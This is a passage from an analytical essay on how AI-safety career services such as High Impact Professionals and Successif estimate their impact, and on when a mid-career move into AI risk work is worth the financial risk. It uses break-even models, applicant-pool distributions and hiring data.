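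**credited value = yearly value of the role × individual adjustment × programme adjustment × 2.5**

It uses the contract's length instead if that is shorter. The memo doesn't define the adjustments, but plausibly the first is the chance that the person wouldn't have made such a move anyway, and the second is the programme's share of the credit.

Suppose someone becomes head of operations at an AI safety organisation, in a role worth $100,000 a year. There is a 30% chance that they would not have made such a move without the programme, and the programme deserves 30% of the credit. The calculation is $100,000 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 2.5 = $22,500. If the programme deserves only 10% of the credit for the same move, the value falls to $7,500.

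The right share of credit for a career change is often unclear. Coefficient Giving describes Simon Ling, a children's doctor who was considering a move into global health. A staff member at 80,000 Hours suggested the Impact Accelerator Program. Ling took it, had further calls with High Impact Professionals, and then volunteered for a charity called Clear Solutions. In June 2025, he became director of High Impact Medicine, which advises doctors on their careers. If 80,000 Hours, High Impact Professionals and Clear Solutions each claimed half the credit, their claims would add up to 150% of one career change.

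The yearly value is even more uncertain, and High Impact Professionals doesn't appear to have published how it calculates it. A charity that treats syphilis can estimate how many infections it prevents, but nobody can observe the AI catastrophes that a research manager helped prevent, so someone has to judge what that job is worth.

High Impact Professionals calls the 2.5-year limit conservative because it counts nothing after that. This is true for people who stay longer, but if someone leaves a permanent job after ten months, the full 2.5 years would be three times as long as they worked, unless the organisation finds out and corrects its estimate.

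#### What the 2025 figures imply

Dividing $2.5 million by 16.2 gives a cost of about $154,000, between the two budgets High Impact Professionals had proposed for the year. In its summary of 2025, the organisation doesn't split the $2.5 million between career changes and giving pledges, but it projects that the pledges will bring in more than its annual operating costs. Friedrich estimated in 2025 that new pledges made up about 10% of the organisation's impact. On that basis, the pledges would be worth about $250,000 and the career changes about $2.25 million, ignoring the small amounts credited for volunteering and saving recruiters' time. With 50 career changes, each would be worth about $45,000.

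| Credited value of each career change | Value of 50 changes | Total with $250,000 from pledges | Return on $154,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $45,000 (implied by the published total) | $2,250,000 | $2,500,000 | about 16 times |
| $22,500 (invented case, 30% share) | $1,125,000 | $1,375,000 | about 9 times |
| $7,500 (invented case, 10% share) | $375,000 | $625,000 | about 4 times |

To reach $45,000, the average role would have to be worth $200,000 a year with both adjustments at 0.3, or $72,000 a year with both at 0.5. Either value is believable for a senior role at an effective employer, and the published figures don't show which is closer to the organisation's assumptions.

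The total seems to depend mainly on the number of career changes. High Impact Professionals reported over $1 million for 20 changes in 2024, over $1.8 million for 36, and $2.5 million for just over 50 in 2025. Each total comes to about $50,000 per change before any deduction for pledges. If the average has stayed that steady, the rules for counting a change matter a great deal, because removing one case would lower the 2025 return by about 0.3.

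The cost estimate leaves out unpaid time. At $50 an hour, the time volunteers spend leading sessions for 216 participants would be worth about $12,000, and the participants' own time, at about 24 hours each, would be worth about $259,000. Including both would raise the cost to about $425,000 and cut the return from 16 times the cost to about 6 times, before counting any time spent looking for jobs. Participants presumably find much of their 24 hours worthwhile in itself, so the lower return may be too low.

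*GWWC's 2025 Impact Evaluation* reports a sevenfold return for Giving What We Can's own work. That figure is based on an estimate of the money donors gave to effective charities because of Giving What We Can, while most of the High Impact Professionals figure is the estimated value of people's work. The two figures therefore don't show that High Impact Professionals does twice as much good per dollar.

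### Following up former participants

High Impact Professionals collects information during the course and one and two months afterwards, and also asks about progress every six months. It can check giving pledges against Giving What We Can's records, but it relies mainly on what people report for career changes. It has acknowledged that not everyone reports back.

The course's published success rate is probably too low because it divides by everyone who took the course, which seems to count people who never reply as not having changed careers. If 60 of 100 participants reply and 20 of them have changed careers, the published share would be 20%. If the other 40 had changed careers at the same rate as those who replied, the true share would be 33%, and if they had done so at half that rate, it would be about 27%. Dividing only by the people who replied would give 33% in either case, which would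 be too high if people who had changed careers were more willing to answer.

The count could also be too high. High Impact Professionals has removed some transitions from it, which suggests that it counted some moves before they were certain, perhaps when someone had an offer that later fell through. It corrected those errors, but someone who starts a new job, leaves after four months and ignores the next reminder would probably stay in the count.

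For its *Half-year update*, 80,000 Hours instead surveyed 91 employers and learned of about 181 new placements through its job board. These include fellowships, contract work and volunteer positions, so 181 is not a count of permanent jobs. Employers may also not know where each person they hired first saw the job. Only 45 organisations gave usable answers to a question about their best candidates, about 21% of whom had come from the board.

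Public career profiles are a third way to check. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* traced more than 600 former participants in AI safety fellowships through LinkedIn. It could include only people who had listed their fellowship there, which is less likely when the fellowship is less competitive. A career service could look up all its participants because it already has a list of them. Two people could then record each participant's job a year after the course without needing the participant to reply. This should work well for experienced professionals, many of whom keep a public profile, though it would miss some freelance work and board positions.

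### Feeling helped and changing careers

80,000 Hours publishes an average usefulness rating for its advising calls. It was 6.03 out of 7 in 2024, and it stayed between 5.88 and 6.03 from 2020 to 2024 while the number of calls more than quadrupled. This suggests that people still found the calls useful as the service grew, but the rating doesn't measure how many of them changed jobs.

The commenter with management coaching experience had raised the same doubt with Successif, and another reader asked for public data on its programmes' effects. When someone asked about its evidence, Successif cited its interviews and anonymous survey.

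This partly answers the objection. Interviews can show which advice people used and where they got stuck, which a placement count can't. But Successif interviewed 24 people, fewer than a quarter of its former advisees at the time, and didn't explain how it chose them. Anonymity makes it easier for people to say that the advising was poor, but it also prevents Successif from linking their answers to the jobs they have a year later. In a preliminary evaluation of a workshop for women, Successif also said that the workshop had helped participants describe their accomplishments to employers, but it gave no details of how it had measured this.

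Successif could keep the anonymous survey for opinions and send a separate, named form asking for each person's employer, job title and start date. Publishing the results for everyone it advised in a given year would take little extra work.

Even a complete count of career changes would include people who would have moved anyway. Of the first 359 participants at High Impact Professionals, 79 moved. If 10% of the participants (36 people) would have moved without the course, it caused 43 of those moves. If 20% (72 people) would have, it caused only 7. Both estimates fit the published figures, and none of the services appears to have a comparison group that could show which is closer.

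Probably Good tries to estimate its effect on career changes by asking people how likely they were to change careers without its help. It also considers their comments and which of its services they used, and it calls the method "very much a work in progress". People's answers are some evidence, especially when they can name a job they would never otherwise have heard of, but people who have just received free help may overstate how much it mattered. The participant who went to work for Utah credited High Impact Professionals with a pivotal role in restarting their job search. However, they had worked in AI safety before and can't know whether they would have gone back a few months later anyway.

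Coefficient Giving, which funds both High Impact Professionals and Probably Good, acknowledges that career services are harder to evaluate than most of the work it supports, and that the full effects of a career change can take years to appear. It is fairly easy to find out whether someone has changed jobs after a year, but the main difficulty is knowing what they would have done without help.

### A waiting-list trial

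High Impact Professionals could test this by randomly choosing which accepted applicants take its course straight away and which take it later, so everyone would still get a place.

The wait would have to be longer than the 15 weeks that separated the starts of the three rounds in 2026, because people who waited for just one round would start the course before most of the first group had time to find a job. A one-year wait would allow a fair comparison at twelve months.

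With 200 people in each group, the trial would have about a four in five chance of detecting a true difference between 20% and 10% (at the usual 5% significance threshold). Recruiting that many people would take about four rounds of the current size. Detecting a difference between 20% and 15% would require about 900 people in each group, or nearly six years of applicants.

High Impact Professionals would need to define "high-impact career" before the trial began. Someone who didn't know which group each person was in would then decide whether each new job counted. The analysis should keep everyone in the group they were assigned to, including people who dropped out, because excluding dropouts would remove the least committed people from the course group but not from the waiting group.

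Waiting could also change how people behave. Someone with a place on next year's course might put off applying for jobs until then, which would make the course look more effective than it is. Others might go to 80,000 Hours or Probably Good in the meantime, which would make it look less effective. The trial should record both. It would also need to check separately whether participants were simply taking jobs from other good candidates.

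The effect on moves into AI risk work would be much harder to test separately. If only a fifth of career changes were into AI, the trial might have to detect a difference between 4% and 2%, which would take more than 1,100 people in each group. Most of Successif's advisees already want AI jobs, so it could use a smaller trial. But it has so few advisees that it would probably have to run the trial for several years or combine its results with another service's.

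A year is a long wait for people who think AI risks are urgent. Offering the waiting group the free workbook would make the delay easier to accept. The trial would then measure how much the group sessions and follow-up add to the workbook, which a funder would need to know before paying for more rounds.

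## When a career change into AI risk work is worth attempting

Someone with a secure job needs to know how likely they are to get an offer in AI risk work, and what they would lose if they tried and failed. Successif reports hundreds of applicants for a single post, and sometimes more than a thousand.

### How crowded the field is

No AI risk employer appears to have published a full count of applicants and hires for 2026. The most detailed account from a similar employer is *From job posting to hire* (2026) by Mieux Donner, a small French charity that raises money for charities it considers highly effective. The charity advertised four roles, planned to fill two, and hired three people from 424 applications.

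| Stage | Took part | Passed | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written application | 424 | 189 | 45% |
| Practical exercises | 163 | 27 | 17% |
| Working session | 27 | 9 | 33% |
| Final interview | 9 | 4 | 44% |

At the start, an average applicant had a 0.7% chance of being one of the three, but for those who reached the final interview, the chance was one in three. Applicants can therefore learn little about their own odds from the number of applicants, and much more from how far they get in a hiring round.

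Hiring in AI risk work seems similar. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of what organisations have written about hiring, reports, on anecdotal evidence, that many openings for generalists attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the employer's expectations. The review also found that many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, yet often leave places unfilled.

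Interest is growing quickly. Kairos received 6,000 applications for the latest round of SPAR, its research training programme, up from 2,400 six months earlier. It expects to accept well over 500 people, or at least 8% of applicants. The number of strong applications also grew, but more slowly than the total, so competition has probably increased less than the number of applications.

### One person's gamble

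In October 2025, *Advice to pivot into AI safety is reasonably failure prone* (MacKinlay, 2025) set out a simple model of the decision. Its example is Alice, a senior software engineer in her mid-30s who gives about 10% of her income to charity. She has saved enough to live for six months without pay and wants to spend that time applying to AI safety organisations.

MacKinlay measures everything in dollars, including the good that a job does, which counts as much as a donation that would do the same good. Four quantities decide whether Alice should try:

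- *c*, the yearly cost of being out of work
- *a*, the number of applications she can make in a year
- *g*, the yearly gain if she gets a job
- *d*, the rate at which she discounts future gains

A gain of *g* every year is worth *g/d* today. At a discount rate of 0.25, for example, it is worth four years' gains. If each application has a chance *p* of success, a year of searching brings an expected gain of *a × p × g/d*. The search breaks even when this equals *c*, which gives:

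**break-even chance per application = (c × d) / (a × g)**

Suppose being out of work costs $60,000 a year, the discount rate is 0.25, and the person can make 20 applications a year for jobs that would leave them $50,000 a year better off. The break-even chance of success per application is ($60,000 × 0.25) / (20 × $50,000), or 1.5%.

Ten applications in six months, each with a 1.5% chance of success, give about a 14% chance of at least one offer. A job is worth $200,000 in this example, so the expected gain is about $28,000. The expected cost is also about $28,000, slightly less than the cost of a full six months because an early offer would end the search. The search breaks even on average but fails about 86% of the time, so a high failure rate alone does not show that advisers are giving bad advice.

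The chance of success needed to break even on a career change doesn't depend on how much someone has saved, though a person with a year's savings can risk more than a person with six months'.

The yearly gain is the hardest number to estimate, and the break-even chance depends heavily on it. The $50,000 might come from work that does as much good as a $100,000 donation, minus a $40,000 pay cut and $10,000 in donations the person can no longer afford. If the work is worth only $60,000, the gain falls to $10,000 and the break-even chance rises to 7.5%. If it is worth less than $50,000, no chance of success is high enough. Someone who expects the job to be useful for only about two years might use a discount rate of 0.5, which doubles the break-even chance to 3% if the gain is still $50,000.

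MacKinlay points out that Alice could do good more safely by giving AI safety organisations the $25,000 that six months of searching would cost her.

### What an extra applicant adds

MacKinlay's calculation for the field as a whole leaves out Alice's lost salary, although losing it is bad for her. The only loss it counts is the good she stops doing, which in her case is $18,000 a year in donations, or $9,000 over six months. In return, employers have one more applicant to choose from, who may be better than all the others.

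How much that is worth depends on how much the candidates differ in ability. Suppose one post opens, and each applicant takes six months off work and gives up $5,000 in donations to try for it. The average applicant would do $100,000 worth of good a year in the post, and the employer always picks the best one. The table compares three ways ability might vary among 100 applicants. MacKinlay uses the exponential and heavy-tailed distributions. The evenly spread distribution is an extra case in which candidates are more alike.

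| | Evenly spread | Exponential | Heavy-tailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best applicant, yearly value | $198,000 | $519,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Runner-up, yearly value | $196,000 | $419,000 | $499,000 |
| Difference between them | $2,000 | $100,000 | $501,000 |
| Yearly gain from a 101st applicant | $19 | $990 | $4,990 |
| Applicants worth having in total | 12 | 80 | 1,600 |

In the evenly spread case, every value from zero to $200,000 is equally likely. In the exponential case, the stronger the candidate, the rarer they are. The heavy-tailed case (a Fréchet distribution with shape parameter 2) includes a few people worth many times the average.

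The last row shows the best number of applicants, beyond which the next one would add less than the $5,000 they give up. It values each yearly gain at four times its size. The best number is 20 times as high in the heavy-tailed case as in the exponential one, although the average applicant is equally good in both. Encouraging hundreds of people to try could therefore be excellent or wasteful, depending on which distribution is closer to the truth, and nobody appears to have measured that.

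### The person displaced

The table also shows why a successful applicant shouldn't take credit for all the good they do in the job. In the exponential case, the person hired does $519,000 worth of good a year, but the runner-up would have done $419,000 worth. The difference averages $100,000 however many people apply. In the heavy-tailed case, the difference grows with the number of applicants. It would be about $1 million with 400 applicants instead of 100, because the best person in a larger pool is more likely to be exceptional.

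The runner-up may also do something else useful. If they take another AI risk job, their work isn't lost to the field, though they may displace someone else in turn. The field then loses the work of whoever ends up without a job, who is probably a weaker candidate than the first runner-up.

Successif argues that very experienced people may need longer to find the right role, but make more difference once they find it. The second claim is plausible for unusual jobs, where the second-best candidate may have none of the key experience. In an ordinary finance job, the second-best candidate could probably do the work almost as well.

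### Whether too many people try

MacKinlay also estimates how many people would attempt a career change if each acted in their own interest. In one heavy-tailed example, about 30,000 entrants would be best for the field, but more than 400,000 would enter. In the exponential case, too few people would enter.

The explanation for the surplus is doubtful. MacKinlay compares the $18,000 a year in donations that Alice gives up with the $690 a year of expected benefit that would make one more application worthwhile for her. This comparison assumes that a single application is as likely to succeed as the whole search, and that the search lasts a long time.

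Comparing whole attempts gives the opposite result. Six months of searching costs Alice $25,000 and the public $9,000. If she counted only the extra good she would do compared with the person she displaced, and valued it as highly as her own money, she would try only if she expected to do at least $25,000 worth. The field would benefit from anything over $9,000, so she would be too cautious.

A better reason to expect too many applicants is that people ignore displacement. In the exponential case, someone with a one in 100 chance might count all $519,000 a year as their own impact and put the expected benefit of trying at about $21,000. The true figure is $4,000, less than the $5,000 they would stop donating. An adviser could correct this mistake by asking who would probably do the job otherwise.

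### Arguments for recruiting widely

High Impact Professionals argues that when employers hire experienced people, the top candidate is often much stronger than the next. If so, the field is closer to the heavy-tailed case, and a large pool of candidates is worth having. High Impact Professionals sees many mid-career candidates but gave no figures, and its programme depends on the claim being true. Kairos also assumes that a few people account for much of the benefit, and focuses on roughly the top tenth of SPAR participants.

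Mieux Donner's results suggest the opposite, though one hiring round is weak evidence. Four people met its standard for two planned posts, so the best two can't have been far better than everyone else. But it then changed its plans and hired a third person part-time. An additional good candidate can sometimes lead an employer to create a post, and that candidate then displaces nobody.

MacKinlay's model covers only people who apply to existing organisations, so it leaves out the roles that High Impact Professionals' participants create by founding new organisations. Some hires at existing organisations can also create jobs. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a good head of operations may allow an organisation to hire several more researchers. Experienced managers could therefore contribute much more than their advantage over the next-best applicant.

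In *80,000 Hours says we need more people* (2026), Nick asked why strong candidates struggle to find jobs if the work is so neglected. Barnes, who manages the 80,000 Hours job board, replied that people with great credentials often lack the skills or knowledge of the field that a role requires, and that organisations find it hard to manage more staff. Nick answered that employers can be this selective only because they have plenty of applicants, and that if management is the bottleneck, funders should pay for more managers and training.

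Both may be right. A field can be short of people who can run a team while its employers turn away hundreds of applicants who would need supervision. In that case, "we need more people" is misleading advice for those applicants.

*The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, by a Coefficient Giving staff member, argues that many people now joining AI safety organisations would do more good by helping bring others into the field. It reasons that one recruiter can bring in several workers, and it cites surveys of people already working on AI risk. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* describes one such survey, in which more than 60% of several hundred people in the field named a specific recruitment or training project as one of the most important influences on their path.

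This is good evidence that such projects have brought people into the field. But the survey covered only people already in it, so it doesn't show how many others followed the same encouragement and failed to get in. If a project led 50 people into AI risk work and 500 into unsuccessful job searches, the survey would miss the 500.

### Limiting applications

Commenting on Nick's post, Anaeli V. argued that if only a tenth as many people applied, the best applicants would be about as good and everyone else would save a lot of time. Another commenter supported closing applications after a set number, such as 70.

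Whether this would work also depends on how candidates' value is distributed. In the evenly spread case, cutting applicants from 1,000 to 100 would lower the value of the best one by less than 1%. In the exponential case, it would lower that value from $749,000 to $519,000 a year, a loss of about $920,000 at four times the yearly value. If each application takes two hours, the 900 people who didn't apply would save 1,800 hours, or about one person's working year. In the exponential case, the time saved would not be worth the loss if the employer can reliably pick out the best candidate.

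The answer changes if applicants also leave their jobs. If each of those 900 people donated $5,000 less as a result, the loss would total $4.5 million, far more than the employer gained from having them in the pool. Applying while still employed takes little enough effort that it may be worthwhile even with a small chance of success, but resigning to apply is much harder to justify.

A cap on numbers would also favour whoever hears about the job first, probably people who already have contacts in the field rather than a hospital manager who finds the advert a week later.

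Ula Zarosa, who has worked at charities in the effective altruism movement, doubted that organisations could explain the odds without putting off some of the people they most need. That is a real drawback, but another commenter compared the current advertising to a restaurant that promotes a dish all over the city and runs out after 50 customers. The restaurant could keep advertising as long as it mentioned the limit. A parent with small children, a demanding job and no elite degree wanted to be told if employers could fill all their posts with graduates of top colleges, which would help someone with so little spare time more than encouragement would.

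### How the assumptions hold up

#### Returning to the old job

MacKinlay assumes that Alice can go back to her old job if she fails, and admits this is optimistic. If she needed another three months to find work, at a cost of $15,000, the break-even chance of success in the invented case would rise from 1.5% to about 2.2%. A permanent drop in salary would raise it further. Returning to work may be fairly easy for a teacher or nurse, but harder for a senior manager in a small industry, where similar posts rarely open.

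#### Independent applications

The 14% chance of an offer is right only if each application has the same, independent chance of success. Someone who doesn't suit one job probably doesn't suit similar ones either. If one person in ten has a 15% chance at each application and the others have none, the average chance is still 1.5%, but a randomly chosen person has only about an 8% chance of getting an offer from ten applications.

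Rejections are also more informative than the simple model implies. Someone who has been rejected ten times is much less likely to be the one person in ten whom employers want, so their estimated chance on the next application falls from 1.5% to about 0.3%.

#### Perfect selection

Employers can't see exactly how good each candidate is, so they can't always hire the best, although MacKinlay assumes they can. Mieux Donner found that scores on the written application were almost unrelated to performance on the practical exercises. The weakest applicants never reached the exercises, which would make the relationship look weaker than it is. Even so, Mieux Donner rejected more than half its applicants based on the written application, and some of them would probably have done well in the exercises.

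*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* notes that even the best assessment methods correlate only moderately with job performance. A commenter on *New talent is coming to AI safety* wrote that staff with no specialist knowledge of recruitment often do the hiring.

Suppose employers' scores correlate at 0.5 with later performance, and both follow a bell curve. If employers hire the top scorer, that person will on average outperform an average applicant by only half as much as the best applicant would. The person hired is also, on average, only half as far ahead of the runner-up as their scores suggest. Larger applicant pools therefore help less than the table implies, and better work tests might do more good than more advertising.

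The model leaves out the time employers spend reading applications, on the assumption that they stop when they have seen enough. Mieux Donner, which had the equivalent of about two full-time staff, kept reading. It spent around 100 hours reviewing candidates, and some applicants waited nearly three weeks for a reply.

#### Leaving work first

This assumption is the easiest to change. Suppose the person in the invented case stays in their job and spends ten hours of their own time on each application. If their time is worth $50 an hour, each application costs $500. A job is still worth $200,000 to them, so the break-even chance per application is 0.25%, a sixth of the earlier figure. It stays the same if they make only five applications a year, because the total cost falls in proportion to the number of applications.

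The average applicant's 0.7% chance at Mieux Donner is between the two thresholds, so applying in the evenings would be worthwhile, but quitting a job to apply would not.

Some applications take longer. One person in *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025) spent 22 hours on an unsuccessful application to MATS. They spent 4 hours on the general form, from which they reused answers elsewhere, 13 on sections for particular research streams, 2 on a coding assessment and 3 on a work test. At $50 an hour, that comes to $1,100. If a place were worth $200,000, the application would need about a 0.55% chance of success to justify the time, and the applicant put the acceptance rate at roughly 5% to 8%. A temporary fellowship is presumably worth less than a permanent job, but at those odds it could justify the time even if it were worth a tenth as much.

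Keeping a job while retraining slows people down, which matters more to those who think AI risks are urgent. Kairos reports that more people are leaving well-paid jobs to retrain quickly, and that the most promising people in its programmes now start contributing within about five to nine months. But those are the strongest members of mostly early-career groups, so their results don't show that leaving a job would work out for a 45-year-old with a mortgage, who is taking a bigger risk.

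Some people have good reasons to resign before they have a job offer. Their employer may object to outside writing, their hours may leave no time for interviews, or a redundancy payment may make a few months off much easier to afford. For most others, it is better to wait for an offer.

### What advisers could do

Advisers could help most by publishing success rates by background. An overall figure, such as the share of course participants whom High Impact Professionals counts as having moved, combines people with very different prospects. It would be more useful to show how many operations managers, engineers, lawyers and teachers tried to enter AI risk work, how many in each group succeeded, how long they took and how many left their jobs first.

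The figures would be rough. If a service advised 40 operations managers and eight found jobs, the observed success rate would be 20%, but the true rate could easily be anywhere from 10% to 35%. A manager could still learn from that range that an attempt is neither hopeless nor likely to succeed. In *An AI safety career switch postmortem*, a former software developer whose attempt failed tells readers not to rely on one case and to look for a good survey of people who have tried. None of the career services appears to have published one.

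MacKinlay suggests that advisers also record their predictions and check them later. An adviser might give some clients a 30% chance of finding a job within a year. If about three in ten of them find one, the adviser is well calibrated. If only one in ten does, the adviser is too encouraging, even if the clients are grateful for the advice. Employers could help by publishing the number of people who pass each stage of hiring, as Mieux Donner did.

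Advisers should normally tell people to apply before they resign. MacKinlay also suggests that people apply for a career-transition grant and stay in their current job if the funder refuses. A grant lowers the cost of trying, and a refusal is useful information. But funders make mistakes, so one refusal should count for less than several poor results on work tests.

Agreeing in advance on when to stop would also help. Someone living on savings needs a limit, even though advisers rightly warn people not to give up after a few rejections. Suppose an adviser thinks there is a 30% chance that employers want someone with a client's skills. If they do, each application has a 15% chance of success, and if they don't, it has none. Suppose also that the client needs at least a 1.5% chance per application to justify staying out of work. The client starts with an average chance of 4.5%, which falls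 to about 1.35% after nine rejections, just below that threshold.

The limit should depend on how far the applications got. Nine rejections at the first stage suggest that the client's CV is poor or that they are applying for the wrong jobs, and an adviser can help with both. Two or three final interviews are a good reason to continue, even without an offer. Mieux Donner told finalists that they had a 20% to 30% chance, and gave feedback on each exercise to everyone it rejected after the exercises. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* recommends that fellowships tell people when they met the standard but missed out for lack of places. Those people should probably apply again, while someone who fell well short may need a different kind of role.

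A client who reaches the limit can return to paid work, resume any donations, and continue to apply, but only for jobs that fit their experience unusually well.
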